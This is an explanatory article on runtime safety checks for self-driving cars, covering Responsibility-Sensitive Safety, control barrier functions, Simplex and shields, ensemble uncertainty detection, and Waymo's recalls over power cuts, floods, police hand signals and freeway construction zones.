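The best-known set of invariant checks for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. Its five rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something other drivers give, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid any crash that the car can avoid without causing another.

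The first rule requires a safe gap to the vehicle in front. In the worst case, that vehicle suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front one. The rear car's response time is ρ, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, and b_r is the least it will brake afterwards. The hardest braking expected from the front car is b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the front car covers while stopping.

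Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1, or about 62 metres. If the obstacle ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the safe gap is about 101 metres.

When the gap becomes too short, the car must make a "proper response". After the response time, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. The gap is safe when the car first sets off. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies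 each step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion along the road. When several vehicles are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap of 62 metres is about 8 metres too short, and the rear car hits it at about 8 metres per second. If ice limits the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the safe gap rises to about 149 metres, so even this physical check depends on knowing the road surface. The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse and that the software has the correct distance and speeds.

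Developers could choose more cautious values, but the car would then drive more defensively. With no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the formula treats every vehicle ahead as stationary and requires a 101-metre gap, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what one driver may assume about another.

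### Enforcing a condition on a learned policy

A *control barrier function* can correct a learned policy's command by the smallest amount necessary. It is a function h of the car's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a car approaching a parked van, h could be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2b)

where d is the distance to the van, v the car's speed and b its braking rate. For h to be a control barrier function, the car must always have some available command that satisfies

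dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets the spare distance shrink quickly when there is plenty of it, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all when it reaches zero. Ames and colleagues show that a car that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition stays there. If noise or a modelling error pushes the car out, the same condition brings it back.

If k is the learned policy's command, the software solves

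minimise ½·‖u − k‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

and sends the resulting command u to the car. This is a *quadratic program*, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve quickly. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, b is 4 metres per second squared and α(h) is simply h per second. The condition then limits acceleration to 4·(h/10 − 1). At 32.5 metres from the van, h is 20 and the limit is 4, so the policy can drive more or less as it likes. At 20 metres, h is 7.5 and the limit is −1. If the policy wants to hold its speed, the software brakes gently instead, but if the policy is already braking at 2, the software changes nothing. At 12.5 metres, the car has to brake at the full 4.

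The program may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the machine's limits, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of the same car, the condition requires braking at 7 m/s², which may be impossible on a wet road. The filter can also bring a system to rest somewhere other than its goal, a problem that *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses. A car, for example, could wait behind the van indefinitely.

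In the *Simplex* arrangement, a complex controller, which engineers cannot fully verify, normally drives the car, and a simple, verified one takes over when a monitor detects danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the car safe, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a *recoverable* state. If the simple controller needs 12.5 metres to stop a car moving at 10 metres per second, and the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch with at least 13.5 metres left.

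The switching rule is the difficult part of the design. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design it for each use. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) layers two RSS-based backup controllers, and the second takes over before the first runs out of safe options.

In reinforcement learning, a *shield* prevents unsafe actions while the policy is learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets it choose freely but replaces unsafe choices. Both require a simplified formal model of the environment. Engineers can write such a model for a water tank, one of the paper's examples. A model of a city street is likely to omit some hazards, and the shield offers no protection against those.

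Conditions can also conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system used on cars developed by nuTonomy. A *rulebook* ranks rules by priority, and each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. Suppose one path crosses a solid line by half a metre and another passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist. If clearance from cyclists ranks above both staying within the line and saving time, the car crosses the line, however much time the other path would save. If the violations were added up in a weighted sum instead, a large enough time saving could outweigh the danger to the cyclist.

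A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked against each other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls these rules *incomparable*. If one path breaks the first rule of such a pair and another path breaks the second, the rulebook gives no basis for choosing between the paths. A rule that the car may break to satisfy a higher-ranked one is not an invariant, so only the highest-ranked rules in a rulebook come close to being invariants.

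### Learned planners with and without a check

Several recent experiments added a check to a trained planner without retraining it. The table compares collisions and success rates in simulation. The tests and the definitions of a collision differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Planner and addition | Collisions without | Collisions with | Success without | Success with | Source |
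|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6, five rules | 15.0% of routes (static objects) | 7.7% | 70.7% | 81.3% | Patiño Idarraga and colleagues |
| SparseDriveV2, rule-based path check | 0.445 per route | 0.095 | 63.4% | 60.0% | *AutoAgent0* |
| VAD, path refinement, clearance test and braking | 8.19 per km | 5.62 | 20.9% | 28.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| UniAD, learned risk monitor and braking | 63.9% | 23.7% | – | – | *Collision Risk Estimation* |

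The guard in the first row comes from *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Its rules combine physical conditions with traffic law, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. When a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance and considers only objects close to the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for vehicles parked at the kerb.

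Collisions with pedestrians also fell, from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and ran out of time more often. The success rate doesn't count slow driving as a failure, so it overstates the guard's benefit to passengers who care about travel time. The success rates in the table are for new Fail2Drive routes. On familiar routes, where the policy needed less help, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

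These figures suggest that the guard helps most in unfamiliar scenes. However, the results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between the runs may account for part of the change.

The check in *AutoAgent0* reduced collisions by almost four-fifths but slightly lowered the success rate. The same study tried braking whenever SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, broke an RSS distance. The success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6% on a smaller set of routes. This was not a full test of RSS, because the software could replace the planner's path only with one that scored higher on a separate measure. A real RSS layer would override the planner regardless of that score.

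Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, avoided much of this loss by generating several paths before checking them. Their software varies the path planned by VAD, an end-to-end model, for instance by braking or moving sideways. It rejects any version that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position during the next three seconds. On the full set of 220 routes, VAD alone completed an average of 56% of each route, compared with 72% with these additions.

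Most of the extra progress probably came from the adjusted paths, since a check can only reject paths. To test the check, Hu and colleagues removed it on 36 of the routes and kept everything else the same. Collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven barely changed. In another version, they kept the check but removed the part of the software that rewards progress. Collisions fell to 2, but the car completed only 58% of each route instead of 75%, and a car that stalls early may never reach the dangerous part.

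Hu and colleagues call their check "prediction-conditioned" and do not claim that it guarantees safety. It covers only each road user's most likely movement. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of cases where no path passed rose from 11% to 23%. RSS involves the same compromise in its choice of braking rates.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), in the last row of the table, uses a learned monitor instead of a fixed rule. The tests simulate imminent collisions, and once the monitor triggers the brake, the car stays stopped until the test ends. Collisions with stationary obstacles almost disappeared, but the collision rate was still 56% when another road user approached head-on. Stopping doesn't take the car out of the path of an oncoming vehicle. The tests also don't measure how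 often the monitor would stop the car needlessly on an ordinary drive.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports that its filter eliminated every collision in 100 test cases at a simulated junction without signals, including 15 that had occurred with five vehicles. The filter also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

Making a check stricter only when the policy has low confidence could reduce such interventions. In preliminary tests on small-scale cars, the filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. But a policy may be wrong with high confidence, as a camera-only policy might be in front of a painted wall, and the filter would then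 be most permissive when the car most needed it to intervene.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs a check of this kind in its cars and calls having one "non-negotiable". Its validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not just a list of formulas like RSS. Waymo doesn't explain which judgements follow fixed rules and which come from a trained model. This matters because a formula can be used to prove that a gap is long enough under stated assumptions, whereas a trained model's judgement that a path is safe is another prediction that may fail in a new scene.

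*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how well two general-purpose vision-language models judge planned paths in CARLA. One flagged 4.6% of the unsafe frames and the other 39.1%, which is a reason for caution about learned checks. Neither model had been trained for the task, so these results are weak evidence about Waymo's purpose-built system. To improve detection, the study sets the alarm threshold using examples with known outcomes, aiming to catch 90% of unsafe cases. But the statistical guarantee behind that target requires new cases to resemble the examples, and out-of-distribution scenes may not.

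The layer is also only partly independent of the foundation model that generates the car's paths. According to Waymo, that model also produces signals for checking them. As with the Critic, a gap in the model can therefore affect the layer. The layer may have other sources of information, such as raw lidar measurements, but Waymo doesn't describe them. Waymo also doesn't publish how many paths the layer rejects, or how many of those would have been safe.

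### The dispute over a separate layer

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no reload button. Waymo also argues that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. But Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their end-to-end systems can reason like humans. If that is right, a fixed check may add little, and may sometimes override a better decision by the learned policy.

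Some evidence supports this position. A separate check usually works from a simplified description of the scene, which may leave out information the policy used, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Waymo itself argues for fewer, larger models because it thinks relevance should be learned from data rather than set by "brittle human priors", which would include written checks. Better policies also gain less from supervision. The full AutoAgent0 system, which proposes new paths as well as checking them, raised UniAD's average success rate by 37 percentage points but BridgeDrive's by only 5. If policies keep improving, checks could eventually cause more harm through false alarms than they prevent by avoiding collisions.

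BridgeDrive's average gain was small, but its success rate rose by 10.3 percentage points on new routes, compared with only 0.3 on familiar ones. Rare scenes are also where a developer has the least evidence that the policy can manage alone.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on a policy's driving record. To show that a car causes less than one death per billion hours, a developer would need to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after changing the software. They do not think a simulator solves this problem, because one that accurately predicts the old software's crashes may not accurately predict the new software's. Requiring a full restart seems too strict when a developer can compare the two versions on the same scenes. A fixed check still has the advantage that its proof remains valid when the policy changes. Shalev-Shwartz and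 colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Mobileye sells driving systems.

An end-to-end policy can have a separate check, as TFv6, VAD and UniAD did in these experiments. The dispute is therefore narrower than the companies' language suggests. It is over whether developers should require a check, and whether that check should always be able to overrule the policy.

### What a check can know about the road

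The argument's second premise is that software can check some conditions without recognising the kind of scene it is in. The evidence supports this for conditions about physical space. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built uses radar to detect solid objects without identifying them. It stopped the car before a wall with a road painted on it, a scene in which all four of the stronger models failed in the original Fail2Drive tests. A check that measures space independently of the policy can therefore catch some of the policy's mistakes, but one that relies entirely on the policy's list of detected objects will miss any object the policy missed.

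The AutoAgent0 experiments suggest that the checker depends heavily on perception. Giving it extra perception tools to correct missed and false detections raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 60% to 74%. The complete system reached 83%, or 90% when the simulator supplied the true scene. Even with the true scene, the car averaged 0.11 collisions per route, so accurate perception did not make the approved paths completely safe.

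A car can't check its distance from a vehicle its own sensors can't detect, such as one hidden behind a building. *CoSafe* (2026) tested a safety layer that uses information about the whole scene and coordinates between vehicles. Across three learned planners, this layer reduced safety violations by 75% compared with one limited to a single car's view. Part of this improvement may come from the coordination rather than the wider view.

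The premise is much weaker for conditions that depend on meaning. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that RSS, control barrier functions, Simplex and shields generally work with physical quantities such as distance and speed, and are not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or an imagined object. The study also tests a monitor for one such mistake, a mismatch in direction as the car approaches a junction. Engineers can therefore write checks for meaning, but only for misunderstandings they have identified in advance.

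Physical checks can also miss a lane closure. A path between cones that are far enough apart can pass every such check, as can a path past a burning vehicle, so these checks would not necessarily have stopped the seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026.

A rule against driving between cones would not solve this, because roadworks often have cones on both sides of the open lane. The software has to work out which side of the cones is closed, or get this from an up-to-date map. Once it has marked the closed area, an invariant check can keep the car out as reliably as it keeps the car away from a wall. But marking the area requires recognising the scene, and according to the second premise, the check can work without doing that.

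## Recognising doubt and choosing a response

Even if a path into a closed lane passes every physical check, a car could avoid trouble by detecting that the scene is unfamiliar and driving more cautiously. When no check fails, only a measure of the system's uncertainty can trigger a corrective response.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Many networks output a probability with each answer, and a low probability looks like a natural sign of doubt. But it only compares the answers on a fixed list with one another. It doesn't measure how familiar the scene is. Suppose a network classes the lane ahead as open or closed by computing a score z from the camera picture:

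P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose also that z = 2x, where x measures how smooth and unobstructed the road surface looks, and that x lies between −1 and 1 in every training picture. Within that range, the network never gives "open" a probability above 88%. If a flat sheet of floodwater produces x = 5, the probability is 99.995%. The network has no examples near that value, so the formula extends the trend from ordinary roads. Training doesn't correct this, because it penalises wrong answers only in situations in the data.

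A low probability can also be correct in a familiar scene. If half of the recorded drivers went left around a traffic island and half went right, a well-trained policy should give each path about 50%. More recordings won't change that figure. A detector of unfamiliar scenes has to measure *epistemic uncertainty* instead, which comes from a lack of examples and can be reduced with more data.

### Scores for unfamiliar scenes

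One method uses a second network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Developers train it on ordinary driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The *reconstruction score* is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. A small but important object may hardly affect the score. If a deer covers 1% of the picture and its pixels have ten times the usual error, the average error rises by only 9%. Wet leaves across the whole picture could raise the average much more.

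A *density score* is the probability density that a model of ordinary scenes assigns to a new scene, and a low score suggests that the scene is unusual. The score has a similar weakness, because it covers everything in the picture, including details that don't affect the driving. Heavy rain may lower it more than an officer's raised hand does.

A vision-language model could instead describe the scene and flag anything odd. This is the most promising method for scenes whose meaning is new, since the model may have learned from text what an officer's hand signals mean. But the evidence so far is discouraging. The general-purpose models in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* missed most unsafe frames before the alarm threshold was adjusted, although they were judging planned paths rather than looking for unusual scenes.

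Rule-based planners also need a way to detect unfamiliar scenes. Their software can record that no rule matched a scene, whereas a learned policy outputs a path for any picture it receives. But a default rule can match a scene that no specific rule covers, and the software then records no problem. For example, a planner that classes an unloading lorry as traffic will wait behind it without flagging the scene as unfamiliar.

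### Disagreement between models

Another way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, for the same task and compare their outputs. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble to detect unfamiliar scenes, plan cautiously in them and decide when to ask for help. They wrote that no benchmark at the time tested detection and adaptation together with control of the car.

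Each model in their ensemble starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the same recordings. Given a scene x and a possible path y, model k computes log q_k(y|x), which is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that path. In familiar scenes the models tend to agree, because the recordings constrain them all in much the same way. Elsewhere they have no common examples to hold them together. The detector measures how much their scores for a path vary:

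u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y|x)]

The planner then chooses the path whose lowest score is best:

y* = argmax_y [ min_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(G|y) ]

The last term favours paths that end near the goal G. To see why taking the lowest score helps, suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and three models score three paths that do equally well on the goal term. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average |
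|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −12 | −11 | −12 | −8 |
| Round the island the wrong way | −10 | −1 | −13 | −13 | −8 |
| Round the island the right way | −3 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4 |

Model 1 alone would send the car over the island, and model 2 alone would send it into oncoming traffic. Neither model scores the correct path highest, but no model gives it a very low probability, so its lowest score across the models is higher than any other path's. It also has the highest average score, and Filos and colleagues tested averaging as a less pessimistic alternative to using the lowest score.

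The planners learned from recordings of a rule-based driver in one CARLA town, then were tested on hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles. The training town had none of these. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
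| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The ensemble that used the highest score did worse than the single model on two of the three tasks, so having several models was not enough. The planner also had to choose more cautiously when they disagreed. Even the most cautious version failed on more than half of its roundabout runs. Another planner, which received the true state of the simulator, never completed a roundabout, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem. Each column covers only 40 to 70 runs on four to seven routes, and the differences between the average and lowest scores are within the margin of error.

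On real recordings from Boston, planning with the lowest score reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 3.64 to 3.29 metres. The test was open-loop, and Filos and colleagues could not confirm that the scenes were unfamiliar to the models.

The test of the detector used 50 scenes for each method in which the car crashed, and examined the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single model's score for its path, a kind of density score, was not.

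When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, an extended version of the system requests a path from an expert, follows it and uses it to update the models during the drive. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's rule-based driver, which could respond immediately. A driverless car would have to wait for a person, and updating its models on the road would bypass the simulation and safety review that Waymo requires after retraining. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many examples and can make the models lose earlier skills.

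Disagreement between the models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If they have all learned to respond to cones instead of the blocked lane, they may all favour driving on at a construction site without cones, which would keep u(y) low. Adding more models trained on the same recordings would not help much.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A developer has to choose how much doubt should trigger a response. Filos and colleagues set their threshold using separate data to achieve a chosen rate of missed detections. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous scenes but raises more false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal in a large fleet because most trips are uneventful.

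Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a statement in FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Suppose one trip in 100 includes a scene the system can't handle, and a detector catches 90% of these scenes but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other trips. In half a million trips, it would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, and miss 500 scenes the system can't handle. Although the detector sounds accurate, more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

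Whether this is acceptable depends on how the car responds. Thousands of brief slowdowns may be justified if they prevent a few crashes, but thousands of stops in the road probably are not. A useful test therefore has to count needless stops as well as collisions. The tests of UniAD's learned risk monitor did not do this.

### When each response lowers the risk

Suppose p is the probability that continuing will cause harm, H is how serious that harm would be, and C is the expected harm from stopping, including harm to other people. If stopping reliably avoids the danger, it lowers the risk when

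p · H > C

If the possible harm from continuing is 100 times the expected harm from stopping, the car should stop whenever continuing has more than a 1% chance of causing that harm. Stopping on a railway crossing may be so dangerous that the car should keep moving even if it is very unsure about the road beyond. The software therefore has to estimate how dangerous each alternative is, as well as how unsure it is about the scene.

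| Response | Lowers the risk when | May fail or raise the risk when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car gains a better view or room to stop before it reaches the danger | The car enters the danger anyway, or faster traffic is close behind |
| Stop in the lane | The danger is ahead and drivers behind have time to react | The car is on a railway crossing or in the way of an ambulance |
| Pull over | There is a free space that the car can reliably detect and reach | The car is unsure what is at the side of the road |
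| Take another route | The car detects the problem before the last turning | The same problem affects the whole district |
| Ask remote staff | The car can wait safely and a person can answer in time | Many cars ask at once, or the connection fails |

In *minimal risk condition*, "minimal" means the lowest risk among the states the car can still reach. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice on a narrow bridge but a poor one beside an empty lay-by. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must do it using the perception and planning that are in doubt.

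With *remote assistance*, a person away from the car answers a question or confirms a choice while the car's own software continues to control the driving. This works only if there is enough time. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second gets a warning four seconds before it would reach a stationary hazard, it has 40 metres to stop and needs 12.5 metres when braking at 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, it has 120 metres and needs 112.5 metres, so it has to brake almost immediately, and remote staff can help only after it has stopped or reached safety.

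### The San Francisco power cut

The argument's third premise is that when a check fails or the system is in doubt, a response that lowers the risk is available. In three incidents involving Waymo's cars, a safer response was probably available, but the cars either did not choose it or did not keep to it.

A power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights at major junctions on 20 December 2025. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

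Waymo's cars had a rule to treat junctions with unlit traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm the choice. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

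Waymo gives no figures for its staff, the requests or the cars that stopped, but invented ones can show how such a backlog grows. If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes for an answer. Staffing for an average day isn't enough because every car asks for the same reason at the same time.

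The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately, because each stop may look like a minimal risk condition on its own even when the stops together block the street.

According to Waymo, its cars identified the unlit traffic signals and had a suitable rule for them, but some chose the wrong response and waited in traffic for confirmation. They could have treated the junctions as four-way stops and continued or, where there was room, pulled over before waiting. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

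Waymo is now giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". This should reduce needless requests for human help, but it also removes some human checks. Police directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that treats one of those as a four-way stop may ignore an officer's instructions.

### Flooded roads in San Antonio

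On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that floodwater carried the car into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo car had become stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

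The car detected the water well enough to stop or turn around, but it chose the wrong response. Slowing down can give the sensors more time to judge the depth, but this helps only if the car is prepared to stop before it reaches the water, because it could lose control in deep water even at low speed. In its filings, Waymo lists a similar error, prioritising the wrong hazard, as one possible reason its cars entered freeway construction zones.

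Stopping on such a road in heavy rain is risky because the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and 16 metres from 25, and a wet road may lengthen both distances. This risk might explain why a car would be less likely to stop on faster roads, although Waymo doesn't give a cause in its filing. Even so, a moderate chance of deep water should outweigh the risk of stopping unless another vehicle is very close behind.

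The car could have used weather warnings as well as its own sensors to estimate that chance. FOX Weather reported that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, both with a "Considerable" threat level, and that the airport received 4.42 inches of rain. A planner that combined these warnings with signs of water on the road would have had a much stronger reason to stop.

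Waymo's first repair used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would stay away from floods. This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't improve how the cars respond to deep water. A permanent remedy for the automated driving system (ADS) was still in development in May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

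Restrictions like these depend on predicting where flooding will occur. Another Waymo car became stranded in Atlanta after a heavy downpour in May, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Before resuming passenger service in San Antonio in September, Waymo changed its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route.

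In November, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when San Francisco's streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which relayed a report from the local blog SFist. Stopping before reaching deep water would be a better response than the one in San Antonio, though it would still block traffic. Where another road is open, turning around earlier would avoid both the deep water and the blocked traffic.

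### The officer at the junction

A collision on 8 May 2026 led to Waymo's recall over hand signals, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The car had stopped for an officer, then moved off once crossing traffic hid the officer.

Detection and the first response both worked, but memory failed. In the school-bus recall, cars also stopped correctly and then moved off too early, though the cause may have been different.

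A detector of unfamiliar scenes might not have prevented the collision. If the models in an ensemble used only the current camera images, they could all have predicted that it was safe to go. The models would need the preceding seconds as input, or the software would need to store the officer's instruction separately. For example, it could record "held by officer" when it detects a signal to stop, and block any path into the junction until it detects a signal to go.

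The RSS rule on limited visibility might have helped even without that memory. A planner that followed it would have allowed for a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction, as one did here, and the car might have edged forward slowly enough to stop. It would still have disobeyed the officer, but the collision would have been less likely.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and completed it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. That was six months after the collision. The reports don't explain how the updated software decides when an officer's instruction has ended. If it waits only for a signal to go, it will stay at the line when the officer leaves or restores the traffic lights without waving it on. If it uses a time limit, it may move off while the officer is still holding traffic for a passing lorry. Asking remote staff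 would resolve many of these cases, but during a citywide power cut, with officers at many junctions, a large number of cars could need an answer at once.

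## Whether corrections have held on public roads

An update such as the one for hand signals succeeds only if the same kind of failure stops happening on the road. The argument's fourth premise is that developers can do this by turning a failure into training data or a rule that fixes the whole class of cases. Waymo's fleet has the best-documented record for testing that premise. When Waymo recalls its software, it sends an update to its own cars and files a report with NHTSA on the fault, the remedy and the dates, so anyone can look for the same failure after the update.

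Waymo doesn't explain in these reports whether it retrained a model, wrote a new rule or did both. We can therefore use the record to judge how well Waymo's repairs work, but not whether retraining fixes more than a new rule would.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists 13 cars that entered closed freeway construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, the other seven cars, all in the Bay Area, drove between cones into closed lanes.

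The April measures had not fixed the whole class of failures. They may have worked for ramps, since the Phoenix cars missed signs at an entrance, whereas the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway.

After wrongly entering the zone, the cars also kept driving at speed. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car in May, told CBS News that it sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

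Waymo had said that its cars might have prioritised hazards wrongly or failed to recognise the construction zone. Its June update addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other freeway hazards. The update also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone, so that entering one by mistake would do less harm. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one.

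The sources give different dates for some of these steps. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, but NHTSA's copy of the original filing is dated 17 June. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo said it began the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return to freeways on 29 July. The dates of 25 June and 29 July could both be right if the cars first drove without paying passengers, but Waymo didn't specify in the filing who was on board.

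The failures returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The eight probably include an event on Route 101 near Burlingame, when three cars drove into a construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates it to 5 November. Engadget described the three entries as separate occasions, while the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated them as one incident.

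On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a California Highway Patrol rolling road block. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Police often use these blocks to clear the road for people working ahead. Hogan points out that a car that gets past may be on a road the workers think is effectively closed.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

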